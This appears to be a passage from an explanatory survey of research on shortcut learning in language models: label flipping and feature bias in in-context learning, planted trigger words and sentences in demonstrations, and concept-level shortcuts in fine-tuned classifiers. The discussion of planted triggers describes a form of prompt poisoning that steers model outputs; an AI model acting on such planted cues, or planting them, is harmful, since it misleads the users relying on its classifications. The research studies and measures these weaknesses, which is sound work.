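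Another prize winner, Repetitive Algebra, shows that increasing size can affect model families differently. The prompt contains nine easy equations whose answer is, say, 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a test equation whose answer is 39 again. A model can get the test equation right by copying the most common answer, but not by copying the most recent one. GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse at this with size, while PaLM improved from 22.0% to 90.6%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the different trends.

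The distractor account doesn't easily explain the effect of the planted triggers, because sentiment classification isn't hard for these models. Even OPT-1.3B labelled 90% of clean SST2 reviews correctly. If OPT-13B really is easier to mislead with a trigger word, the reason can't be that it is unable to judge a review.

### How closely models follow the labels

A more plausible explanation is that larger models give more weight to the demonstrations. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the labels but not the texts.

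*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive review might be marked "negative", and accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended more on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format. A model that behaves like this is hard to mislead with wrong labels, because it hardly uses the pairing of labels with texts. But Pan and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used 16 demonstrations and models with at most 13 billion parameters.

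In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations. They used 16 demonstrations per label and 100 test texts per dataset, and left the test labels unchanged. A model that labels 80% of texts correctly after an ordinary prompt would score 20% if it followed a complete flip perfectly, and would stay at 80% if it ignored the flip. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by following the flipped labels perfectly. The smaller models' accuracy changed little and often stayed at or above chance.

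The claim about larger models is partly circular, because Jerry Wei and colleagues sorted GPT-3 by its behaviour and not by its size. It has 175 billion parameters, but they classed it as a small model because its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. The three PaLM models make a cleaner comparison because they shared the same training data and method, and their ability to follow flipped labels increased with size. Other model families do not necessarily ignore flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct and flipped labels over 100 runs on LLaMA and Falcon models, and accuracy was usually significantly lower with the flipped ones. This is a weaker result than a fall below 50%, but it means that the labels had some effect.

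Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, so that a model had to learn from the prompt what each word stood for. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, an inference dataset, PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion.

Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning one helps to reconcile these findings. They tested recognition with random labels and learning with symbols, using GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion and OPT from 350 million to 66 billion. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Accuracy with symbols started lower but rose with both, though less steeply for inference tasks than for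 sentiment tasks. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the ordinary correct labels. So the pairing of texts and labels seemed unimportant in the earlier experiments partly because most of the models were too small, or had too few demonstrations, to make much use of it.

Training also affects this balance. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during a model's training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context performance. They also combined two small models, which together outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

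### From labels back to shortcuts

A model that follows its demonstrations more closely also follows accidental patterns in them. If both positive reviews in a prompt end with "This is a shortcut.", that sentence is paired with the positive label just as the praise is, so a model that learns such pairings well can learn either one.

This is a reason to expect larger models to take more shortcuts, but not a conclusive one. Flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training, so a model that relies more on the prompt will make more errors. With a planted trigger, the demonstrations fit the trigger rule and the sentiment rule equally well, but training favors the sentiment rule, and larger models are usually better at applying it. As models grow, they may become both more influenced by the trigger and better at the real task. Which effect grows faster could depend on the trigger, the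 task and the model family. The uneven results for OPT are roughly consistent with this.

Training to follow instructions also affects how models use the labels in demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With fully flipped labels, PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM never fell meaningfully below chance. Flan-PaLM was also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. A chat model may therefore keep using the ordinary meaning of "positive" when a trigger points the other way. This protection would be weaker if a firm sorted its reviews into "category A" and "category B", because the model would have to infer what the labels mean from the demonstrations, including any accidental pattern in them.

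The original claim covers only GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM's performance followed a U-shaped curve, with the 8-billion-parameter model doing worst. If performance on prompts with triggers followed a similar curve, the GPT-2 and OPT models could easily be too small to show the recovery. In Zhao and colleagues' planted-sentence attack, the much larger Falcon-180B was nearly as easy to mislead on SST2 as OPT-13B, but the two models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

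The evidence on models from 2025 comes from the betting and algebra tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the prize tasks, and most of these models were nearly perfect on both Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, however long they reasoned. The problems had been public for more than two years, so some may have been in the training data. In both tasks, a model can also calculate the answer instead of following the pattern in the demonstrations. This isn't possible with a restaurant review, so the scores are weak evidence about how the same models would handle a planted sentence.

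## When two features fit the demonstrations equally well

Somebody might want to sort reviews by a feature such as topic or length, though not by whether they end with "This is a shortcut." A few demonstrations can easily leave open which feature the user means. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately wrote ambiguous prompts to see which feature GPT-3 would use.

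In one of their prompts, eight favourable film reviews have the label 1 and eight unfavourable restaurant reviews have the label 0. A sentiment rule and a topic rule both reproduce all sixteen labels. The test reviews praise restaurants or criticise films, so the two rules always give opposite answers. The prompt has only "Input:" before each review and "Label:" before each digit, with no description of the task.

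A model's *feature bias* is its tendency to use one feature rather than another when both predict the demonstrations' labels equally well. Si and colleagues measured it on four tasks: sentiment, the toxicity of online comments, natural language inference, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each task, they used the dataset's label as the default feature and paired it with several alternatives. They shuffled the demonstrations, calibrated the label probabilities, and averaged each result over three sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test texts.

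### Accuracy on a feature

Let *h*(*x*) be the label that a feature *h* assigns to a text *x*, and *f*(*x*) the model's answer. The accuracy on *h* is the share of test texts where the two agree:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The expression in the sum equals 1 when *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) and 0 otherwise, and |*D*<sub>test</sub>| is the number of test texts. Here is an invented example with four of them:

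| Test review | Sentiment rule | Topic rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dumplings were superb. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly waiters and a perfect curry. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The plot made no sense. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two hours of dreadful acting. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model's answers match the sentiment rule on three of the four test texts and the topic rule on one, so its accuracy is 75% on sentiment and 25% on topic. The two accuracies always add up to 100% because there are only two labels and the rules give different labels for every test text. The difference of 50 percentage points measures the model's bias towards sentiment.

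A model that answered 1 to everything would score 50% on both features, because half of the test texts are favourable. This is an advantage over the anti-shortcut test sets in the trigger experiments, where a constant answer could look like strong reliance on a shortcut. But a score of 50% is hard to interpret, because the model might be guessing, mixing the two rules, or relying on a third feature.

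### Which features GPT-3 used

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023. Davinci is a base model, trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the default feature. A score below 50 means the model followed the alternative more often.

| Default feature | Alternative feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
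|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| | Contains a word in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Toxicity | Gender, sexuality, race or religion mentioned (average) | 50.3 | 45.3 |
| | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | Contains a word in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| Inference | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
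| | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| | Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | Contains a negation word | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Answer to a question | Four surface features (average) | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models labelled reviews almost entirely by sentiment, except that davinci was nearly undecided when the choice was between sentiment and topic. The digits used as labels may have contributed to the preference for sentiment. Pan and colleagues had found that "0" tended to be associated with negative, and in these prompts 0 always stood for negative. Calibration corrects a general preference for one digit, but it doesn't remove an association between a digit and a sentiment.

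Si and colleagues found no clear preference on toxicity, although davinci leaned towards length and capital letters. When explicitly prompted to judge toxicity, text-davinci-002 matched the labels on only about 60% of the comments, compared with 91% when prompted to identify which religion a comment was about. An even split may therefore mean that the model had trouble recognising toxicity as the dataset's labellers understood it, rather than that it had no preference between two features it could recognise.

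The models differed most on inference and question answering, where davinci leaned towards the alternatives and text-davinci-002 towards the default. Si and colleagues describe davinci as preferring shallow features on these tasks. For inference, this result depends heavily on one alternative, genre, such as whether a text comes from a government document or a novel. Davinci followed the alternatives on 68% of the inference texts overall, but on only 55% when genre is left out and only length, overlap and negation are averaged. Part of davinci's bias may also be a lack of ability, since a model can't base its answers on implication if it can't detect when one sentence implies another.

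One way to check for this is to include test texts on which both rules agree. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) did so in a similar experiment on grammar. The demonstrations turned statements into questions, as in "The cooks have paid" and "Have the cooks paid?" One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "The cooks who have left haven't paid", where the first auxiliary belongs to "who have left". GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly even on sentences where the rules agreed, so their errors elsewhere are weak evidence of which rule they followed. The other models did well on those sentences but varied greatly where the rules disagreed.

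### Attempts to steer the model

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use a particular feature, by changing the prompt in one of four ways:

- They replaced the digits with meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long".
- They put an instruction at the start that described the feature and the labels.
- They added an explanation to each demonstration, for instance that a review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1. The model then wrote its own explanation before answering.
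- They replaced half of the demonstrations with counterexamples, in which the features disagree and the label follows the intended one.

The first row below gives accuracy on the intended feature without any change, and the other rows give the gain or loss in percentage points. The averages for the default features leave out sentiment, which the models already followed closely.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, to default | text-davinci-002, to default | davinci, to alternative | text-davinci-002, to alternative |
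|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Counterexamples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

(The gain of 6.9 points may be a mistake in the paper, since its detailed results for the same features average to a gain of about 11.)

Instructions worked much better on text-davinci-002, the model with instruction training. When the prompt asked whether a review came from the film site IMDb or the restaurant site Yelp, its accuracy on topic rose from 8% to 99%, while davinci's fell from 44% to 22%.

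The averages hide large differences between features. These are the results for text-davinci-002 on inference, where the aim was to make it use the alternative feature:

| Change to the prompt | Government or fiction | Government or telephone | Length | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 39.5 | 27.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| Label words | +66.8 | +58.2 | −4.5 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
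| Instruction | +42.0 | +41.3 | +6.8 | +28.7 | −3.8 |
| Explanations | +47.7 | +51.8 | +26.5 | +9.1 | +3.1 |
| Counterexamples | +37.3 | +45.9 | +12.8 | +0.7 | +12.7 |

Every change made the model use genre more, but it was difficult to make it use length or word overlap. The best result any change achieved for either was about 54%, close to no preference. Davinci already followed overlap on 69.5% of the texts before any change, and all four attempts to strengthen this preference weakened it. Si and colleagues suspect that features like overlap are harder for models to recognise.

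For genre, label words had a larger effect than eight counterexamples. The gap was even larger in question answering, where one alternative feature was whether the question used a form of "be" or of "do". Text-davinci-002 followed this feature on 99.9% of the texts with label words and on 31.1% with counterexamples. This seems odd if the model learns from the examples as data, since only the counterexamples give evidence against the other feature. However, the researchers' list of label words also includes a short question that names each alternative feature, such as "Source?" before "government" or "Question word?" before "be", so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming the feature from the effect of changing the labels. Counterexamples worked better than label words for overlap, and also for capital letters in reviews.

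The model's preference for sentiment over punctuation was the hardest to change. After half of the demonstrations were replaced, the punctuation rule fit all sixteen, while the sentiment rule fit only eight, no better than chance. Text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews. Adding explanations lowered this to about 50%.

Some newer models benefit from demonstrations that identify the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares such demonstrations with ambiguous ones, using Qwen models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the demonstrations that identified the task on both tasks tested, and the advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight.

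### Can an answer to an ambiguous prompt be wrong?

If both rules fit every demonstration and the prompt contains no other information, it seems unfair to call either answer a mistake. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) treat shortcut learning as one form of a broader problem they call task ambiguity, in which the examples don't determine which task the user has in mind. On this view, a model that labels a very positive restaurant review 0 has made a reasonable guess about an incomplete request. Si and colleagues likewise point out that a user could have intended either feature.

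People also have feature biases. Tamkin and colleagues gave participants two labelled sentences that differed in two features, and the instruction didn't say which feature determined the label. Participants mostly scored around 50%, as they should have given the ambiguity. But when the relevant feature was negation, they scored 100%, apparently because "not" stood out to them. They had no more information than in the other cases, but their bias happened to match the feature the experimenters had chosen.

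A little algebra shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a share *q* of users intend the sentiment rule, the rest intend the topic rule, and the model's accuracy on sentiment is *a*. On texts where the rules disagree, the share of answers that match what the user wanted is

$$q\,a + (1-q)(1-a)$$

If half of users want sentiment (*q* = 0.5), the model gives the intended answer half the time whatever it does, so no feature bias is better than any other. But if 90% want sentiment, text-davinci-002 (*a* = 0.924) gives the intended answer 84% of the time and davinci (*a* = 0.561) only 55%. Whenever *q* is above one half, the model does best by always following sentiment. A model can therefore be wrong about an ambiguous prompt in the sense that it guesses poorly what people usually want.

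Real prompts also tend to contain more information than the demonstrations. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", it is fairly clear that the user wants to classify sentiment and not to separate films from restaurants, even though the topic rule still fits the examples. But models don't always follow the usual meaning of the label words. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify sentiment but swapped the two labels in all eight demonstrations. Its accuracy on SST2 was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% with correct labels. This is a harder test than an ambiguous prompt, because the demonstrations contradict the label words instead of only allowing another rule.

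The result on punctuation with counterexamples also can't be excused by ambiguity, because only one of the two rules fit that prompt and text-davinci-002 followed the other.

### Why planted triggers misled models more

Tang and colleagues had the word "Sentiment:" in their template and used "positive" and "negative" as labels. Models followed sentiment less closely with these prompts than with the ones that used digits, even though these contained more information about the task. On SST2, OPT-13B scored 75% with the trigger word and 62% with the trigger sentence, well below the 89% that davinci and the 97% that text-davinci-002 averaged on sentiment. Nobody appears to have run both kinds of prompt on the same range of models, so the explanations have to come from experiments that tested one factor at a time.

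A single repeated character beside the label was not enough to mislead these two models. In the final-punctuation demonstrations, each favourable review ended with an exclamation mark directly before "Label: 1", but both models still followed sentiment on at least 98% of the test reviews.

A longer string might be a stronger trigger. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated a sentence many times while replacing all but a few of its tokens with random ones. In LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, even one unchanged token became more probable as the repetitions increased, and the effect was stronger with four unchanged tokens than with two. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a sentence is a stronger trigger than a word.

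Repetition explains the effect of position less well. When two unchanged tokens in the random sentences were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4. With other tokens in between, it rose to only about 0.2, and the exact distance hardly mattered. In the trigger prompts, the word "Sentiment:" always separates the trigger from the label, so a trigger at the start of a review should work about as well as one at the end. But in Zhao and colleagues' attack, a trigger at the start worked far less well. The random sentences may have been too short to show what happens over the length of a review.

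Yan and colleagues also inserted a phrase of their own into multiple-choice exam questions. They put a polite request such as "Looking forward to your choice." just before "Answer:" in every demonstration whose answer was D, and added the same request to every test question. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points on questions whose answer was D and fell by 1 to 3 points on the others. This effect is small, given that the wording was identical each time and the phrase was in the most favourable position. But each prompt had at most five demonstrations, and there were four possible answers, so many prompts would have contained the phrase once or not at all before the test question.

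The models also differ in size, as OPT-13B has less than a tenth of davinci's 175 billion parameters. However, size doesn't seem to protect models against planted sentences, since Zhao and colleagues' attack also worked on Falcon-180B, which is slightly larger than davinci. Yan and colleagues even found that the effect of repetition grew with size. Si and colleagues left out the smaller GPT-3 models, so there is no comparable test for natural features. On grammar, Mueller and colleagues found that training data and methods explained more of the variation than size did, and that models trained on a lot of computer code did better.

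The number of demonstrations also differed (four in the main trigger experiments, sixteen here), but the trigger experiments gave conflicting results on whether more demonstrations help.

Instruction training is the best-supported explanation, although only for natural features. It can't explain why davinci, a base model, followed sentiment so closely, but it may explain why text-davinci-002 did better on inference and questions. The two models' original training data also differed, which could account for some of the gap. Tamkin and colleagues compared OpenAI models of several sizes with and without training on human feedback, a method of making models follow instructions. The models had to work out from up to twenty examples whether the labels depended on, say, the animal or the location in a sentence. The training greatly improved performance at the largest size but made a smaller model,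 curie, perform worse. The type of training may matter too. In the grammar experiment, text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did worse than text-davinci-002 on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

The training data for these models may have included ambiguous prompts followed by the intended answer. To test whether this kind of training helps, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of their six tasks. The fine-tuned model matched or outperformed text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance.

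## Concepts as shortcuts in fine-tuned classifiers

A model can pick up a planted sentence by matching words, but it can't pick up the food rule that way, because the rule depends on a *concept*, a subject that a text can mention in any wording. For example, a text can mention food with "salsa" or "Thai steak". Yuhang Zhou and colleagues say that a concept-level shortcut occurs when most of the texts that mention a concept in the training data or the prompt have the same label, and the model then wrongly relies on the concept to predict that label for other texts.

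The researchers in this section fine-tuned their models instead of prompting them, so any shortcut is in the weights. (Yuhang Zhou and colleagues also applied their measure to prompts, which the next section covers.)

### Finding and skewing the concepts

Four of their five datasets contain reviews of shoes (Amazon), films (IMDB), businesses (Yelp), and restaurants (CEBaB). The fifth, BoolQ, contains yes-or-no questions about passages. Human annotators had already labeled the concepts in CEBaB. For the other datasets, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) which concepts each text contained, and chose frequent ones whose presence shouldn't affect the right answer. ChatGPT then labeled every text for the chosen concepts twice, and the researchers kept only the labels that matched both times.

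As a check on this method, ChatGPT relabelled "service" in CEBaB and matched the human labels 90.4% of the time. The five human annotators agreed with each other 92.9% of the time on average. This is reassuring about service, but "style" in a shoe review seems harder to pin down. Random labelling errors would put some texts in the wrong group and make the measured bias smaller than the real one.

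Some concepts were already skewed toward one kind of label in the original data. For example, most IMDB reviews that mention music are positive. To strengthen the skew, the researchers made a filtered training set for each concept by removing texts that mention the concept and have the less common kind of label. In the filtered set for "food" in CEBaB, every review that mentions food is positive. Reviews that don't mention food can still be positive or negative, so a model can't label the whole set just by looking for food and still has to learn something about sentiment.

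### Bias@C

If a classifier ignores a concept, it should be equally accurate on positive texts with and without the concept, and likewise on negative texts. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues measure how far a classifier departs from this. For two labels, let

$$\Delta_1 = \text{accuracy}(\text{positive, with } C) - \text{accuracy}(\text{positive, without } C)$$

$$\Delta_0 = \text{accuracy}(\text{negative, with } C) - \text{accuracy}(\text{negative, without } C)$$

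A shortcut from the concept to "positive" makes positive texts easier and negative texts harder, so Δ₁ is above zero and Δ₀ below it. The measure is the difference between them:

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

A value of 0 means no push towards either label, and a negative value means a push towards "negative". With five ratings, the measure averages the same kind of difference over the pairs of ratings.

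Here is an invented classifier with C as food:

| | With food | Without food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive reviews | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 78% | 88% | −10 |

Its Bias@C is 5 − (−10) = 15 percentage points. With only two labels, every error on a negative review is a "positive" answer. When a review mentions food, the share of "positive" answers is therefore 5 points higher for positive reviews and 10 points higher for negative ones. Bias@C is the sum of these two increases, and their average is 7.5 points.

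Plain accuracy largely hides this because a gain on one label cancels a loss on the other. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the classifier scores 86.5% on reviews with food and 89% on those without. The gap is only 2.5 points, which is half the sum of Δ₁ and Δ₀.

In a real example, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had a Bias@C of 12.07 for the concept "music" after training on the original IMDB data. On a balanced set of reviews, its accuracy was 88.93% for those that mentioned music and 91.55% for those that didn't, less than 3 points apart. If both measures describe the same reviews, solving the two equations for Δ₁ and Δ₀ shows that mentioning music was associated with accuracy about 3.4 points higher on positive reviews and 8.7 points lower on negative ones.

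Bias@C compares different reviews rather than the same review with and without the concept, so other differences between the reviews can affect it. For example, some negative reviews praise a film's soundtrack. A classifier with no music shortcut could misclassify these reviews because of the praise, which could make Bias@C positive. A single value is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a change in the value when the same model is trained on different data and given the same test.

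### What the filtered data did

The table shows Bias@C for DistilBERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after training on the original data and on the filtered data. The second column gives the label that remained for texts with the concept.

| Concept | Label kept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, filtered | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
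| Shoes: colour | positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Shoes: style | positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
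| CEBaB: food | positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| CEBaB: service | positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| BoolQ: country | no | −1.22 | −18.90 | −9.72 | −9.67 |
| BoolQ: history | yes | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 |

DistilBERT's bias moved in the expected direction for eleven of the twelve review concepts. The exception was music, where the bias fell even though every remaining music review was positive. The bias for food on Yelp hardly changed. The results don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so the smallest changes may be noise.

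Averaged over the twelve concepts, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 79.38% to 74.31% on reviews with the concept, but only from 78.08% to 76.56% on reviews without it. This difference would be expected if the shortcut caused most of the loss in accuracy. But nearly two-thirds of the drop on reviews with the concept comes from CEBaB, the smallest of the review datasets, where filtering could have left too little data to learn from. Accuracy also fell on CEBaB reviews that don't mention food, from 69.48% to 61.17%.

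Llama 2's accuracy on CEBaB food reviews was 75.57% with the full data, 71.09% when reviews were discarded to balance the labels, and 65.09% with the filtered data. Losing data seems to lower accuracy, and the skew in the filtered data seems to lower it further, although the two reduced sets may differ in size.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss much of a model's reliance on a shortcut, as the BoolQ result for history shows. DistilBERT's Bias@C rose to 50.63, but its accuracy on passages about history fell by less than 3 points, from 57.85% to 55.22%. Its accuracy was not far above guessing to begin with, so the model had learned little about how to answer the questions and had little to rely on besides the shortcut.

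Yuhang Zhou and colleagues report similar patterns in Llama 2, but while the changes were in the same direction as DistilBERT's, they were much smaller. Over the twelve review concepts, the average shift in the expected direction was 6.3 points for DistilBERT and 1.8 for Llama 2. Llama 2, the larger model, may have relied less on the shortcut because it could already classify sentiment well. The training method could also explain the difference, because the researchers updated all of DistilBERT's weights but trained Llama 2 with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

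### Why masking a few words isn't enough

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues suggest that shortcuts spread from one word to another through this similarity. If training links the embedding of "burger" to a positive label, a word with a similar embedding, such as "steak", may also become linked to that label, even if it never appeared in the training data.

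They looked for such similarities in the shoe reviews. For every word *t* and concept *c*, they computed the pointwise mutual information

$$\text{PMI}(t,c) = \log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

where *p*(*t*, *c*) is the share of reviews containing both. The PMI is high when the two occur together much more often than they would by chance. The top ten words for colour included "taupe", "teal" and "champagne", and those for size included "small", "sizing" and "9m". The researchers fed these words to the fine-tuned DistilBERT and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings in its last layer. Four small clusters emerged, each containing words for a single concept. This makes their explanation plausible, but they didn't test whether the model's answers depend on the clusters.

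If this explanation is right, hiding a few words won't remove the shortcut, because other words for the concept remain. For each of the eight concepts with a Bias@C above 1 on the original data, the researchers replaced the ten words with the highest PMI with a mask token and retrained DistilBERT. The mean absolute bias fell only from 4.90 to 4.41, and for colour it rose from 1.38 to 5.94.

They conclude that the shortcut doesn't depend on just a few words. This is probably right, but the test was weak. PMI favours rare words, since a word that occurs in only a few reviews, all about size, gets a very high score. The ten masked words for size include "8w" and "7-75" but not "size", and the ten for style don't include "style". The model could still have relied on a single common word for each concept.

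### Training on names and testing on new ones

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Yuqing Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) test more cleanly whether a shortcut extends to new words. Their benchmark covers seven types of shortcut, grouped under occurrence, style and concept. For one occurrence type, they began each Yelp review with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or a city. Five-star reviews always had a country, one-star reviews always had a city, and reviews with other ratings could have either. The training data used 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test data used 46 other countries and 40 other cities. A second test set reversed the pattern, so that one-star reviews had the countries.

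A model that had only memorised the names would do about equally well on both test sets, because all the names were new. BERT scored 65.2 on the first and 31.8 on the second. It must have learned something about countries and cities as groups, although the fixed opening sentence made the names easy to find. (The scores are macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with how many of the texts with that rating it found, and macro F1 averages this over the ratings.)

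### Mentioning a smell and praising it

The benchmark's two concept tests use beer reviews that rate aroma, appearance and palate (how the beer tastes and feels in the mouth) separately. The model's task is to predict the palate rating, which has four levels. The researchers joined each palate review to a review of another aspect in one of two ways:

- **Presence of a concept.** The added text is about aroma or appearance, and its own rating is random. The higher the palate rating, the more likely the added text is to be about aroma. At the top rating it always is, and at the bottom rating it never is.
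- **Correlated opinions.** The added text is always about aroma, and its rating is the same as the palate rating. A beer that feels wonderful in the mouth also smells wonderful.

The reversed test set for the presence of a concept swaps the probabilities, so that reviews mentioning aroma tend to have poor palate ratings. The reversed set for correlated opinions pairs the two lower palate ratings with the two higher aroma ratings and vice versa. An invented example is "Smells of wet cardboard. Silky and perfectly balanced on the tongue." The correct palate rating is high, but a model that relies on the aroma gives a low one.

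The table gives the macro F1 of four fine-tuned models on the normal test set, followed by the reversed one.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city (Yelp) | 65.2 / 31.8 | 45.9 / 41.6 | 43.1 / 36.2 | 68.9 / 67.1 |
| Presence of aroma | 78.6 / 65.8 | 73.9 / 72.9 | 77.9 / 75.9 | 72.1 / 70.2 |
| Correlated opinions | 90.5 / 69.4 | 79.7 / 77.2 | 78.8 / 69.9 | 66.7 / 44.1 |

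The presence of aroma hardly affected the Llama models, which lost at most 2 points. Correlated opinions caused larger losses of 2.5, 8.9 and 22.6 points, but the results varied a lot between training runs. The loss for Llama 2 13B had a standard deviation of about 12 points and was not statistically significant. Llama 3's loss was significant but had a standard deviation of about 10 points.

It makes sense that opinions are the stronger cue, because praise for a smell uses much of the same language as praise for a taste. So a model that responds only to praise will get most of the matched reviews right. To avoid the shortcut, it has to identify which aspect each opinion is about.

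Llama 3 could do this when the training data required it. In a weaker version of the data, each palate review had an 80% chance, rather than 100%, of being paired with an aroma review with the same rating. All three Llama models then scored within half a point of their normal-test accuracy on the reversed test, and BERT's drop in accuracy shrank from 21.1 points to 5.6. Llama 3's accuracy on the reversed test rose from 50.1% to 76.2%. When the ratings always matched, both the aroma rule and the palate rule fit every training example, much as two features did in the ambiguous prompts of Si and colleagues. In the weaker version, the pairs with different ratings among the other 20% were enough to favour the palate rule.

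Yuqing Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger or newer models are not necessarily more robust. In the test with correlated opinions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more than the 7-billion one, and Llama 3 lost the most. They suggest that better training may make a model more sensitive to subtle cues, but three models are too few to establish this when results vary so much between runs.

### Writing the missing reviews

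The beer results suggest that a dataset needs examples that pair a concept with the label it rarely accompanies. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues tried discarding texts until the labels were balanced for each concept. Because this wastes data, they also had ChatGPT write the missing examples by inserting the concept into reviews that had the scarce label but lacked the concept, without changing the sentiment. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo's unclear signs, which produced a negative review that mentions food.

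For DistilBERT, discarding texts lowered the mean absolute bias from 4.90 to 3.43, and adding generated ones lowered it to 2.74. The generated texts also raised average accuracy on reviews with the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%. But the bias for shoe style fell only from 11.56 to 9.16. Balancing the labels can't remove an association the model had before fine-tuning or make difficult reviews easier.

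The researchers report that the generated texts worked best for Llama 2 as well, but here they were only slightly better than masking. Averaging the published values for ten concepts gives a mean absolute bias of 4.19 with the original data, 2.90 with generated texts and 2.98 with masking. For music, the generated texts raised the bias from 5.35 to 8.01, while masking lowered it to 2.68.

### Ambiance in restaurant reviews

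Researchers have since used CEBaB to deliberately train a shortcut into newer models and then test ways of removing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of reviews where every review that mentioned ambiance had one of the two highest sentiment scores. Concept tags in the reviews made the pattern easier to learn. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, this model was less accurate than one trained without the correlation.

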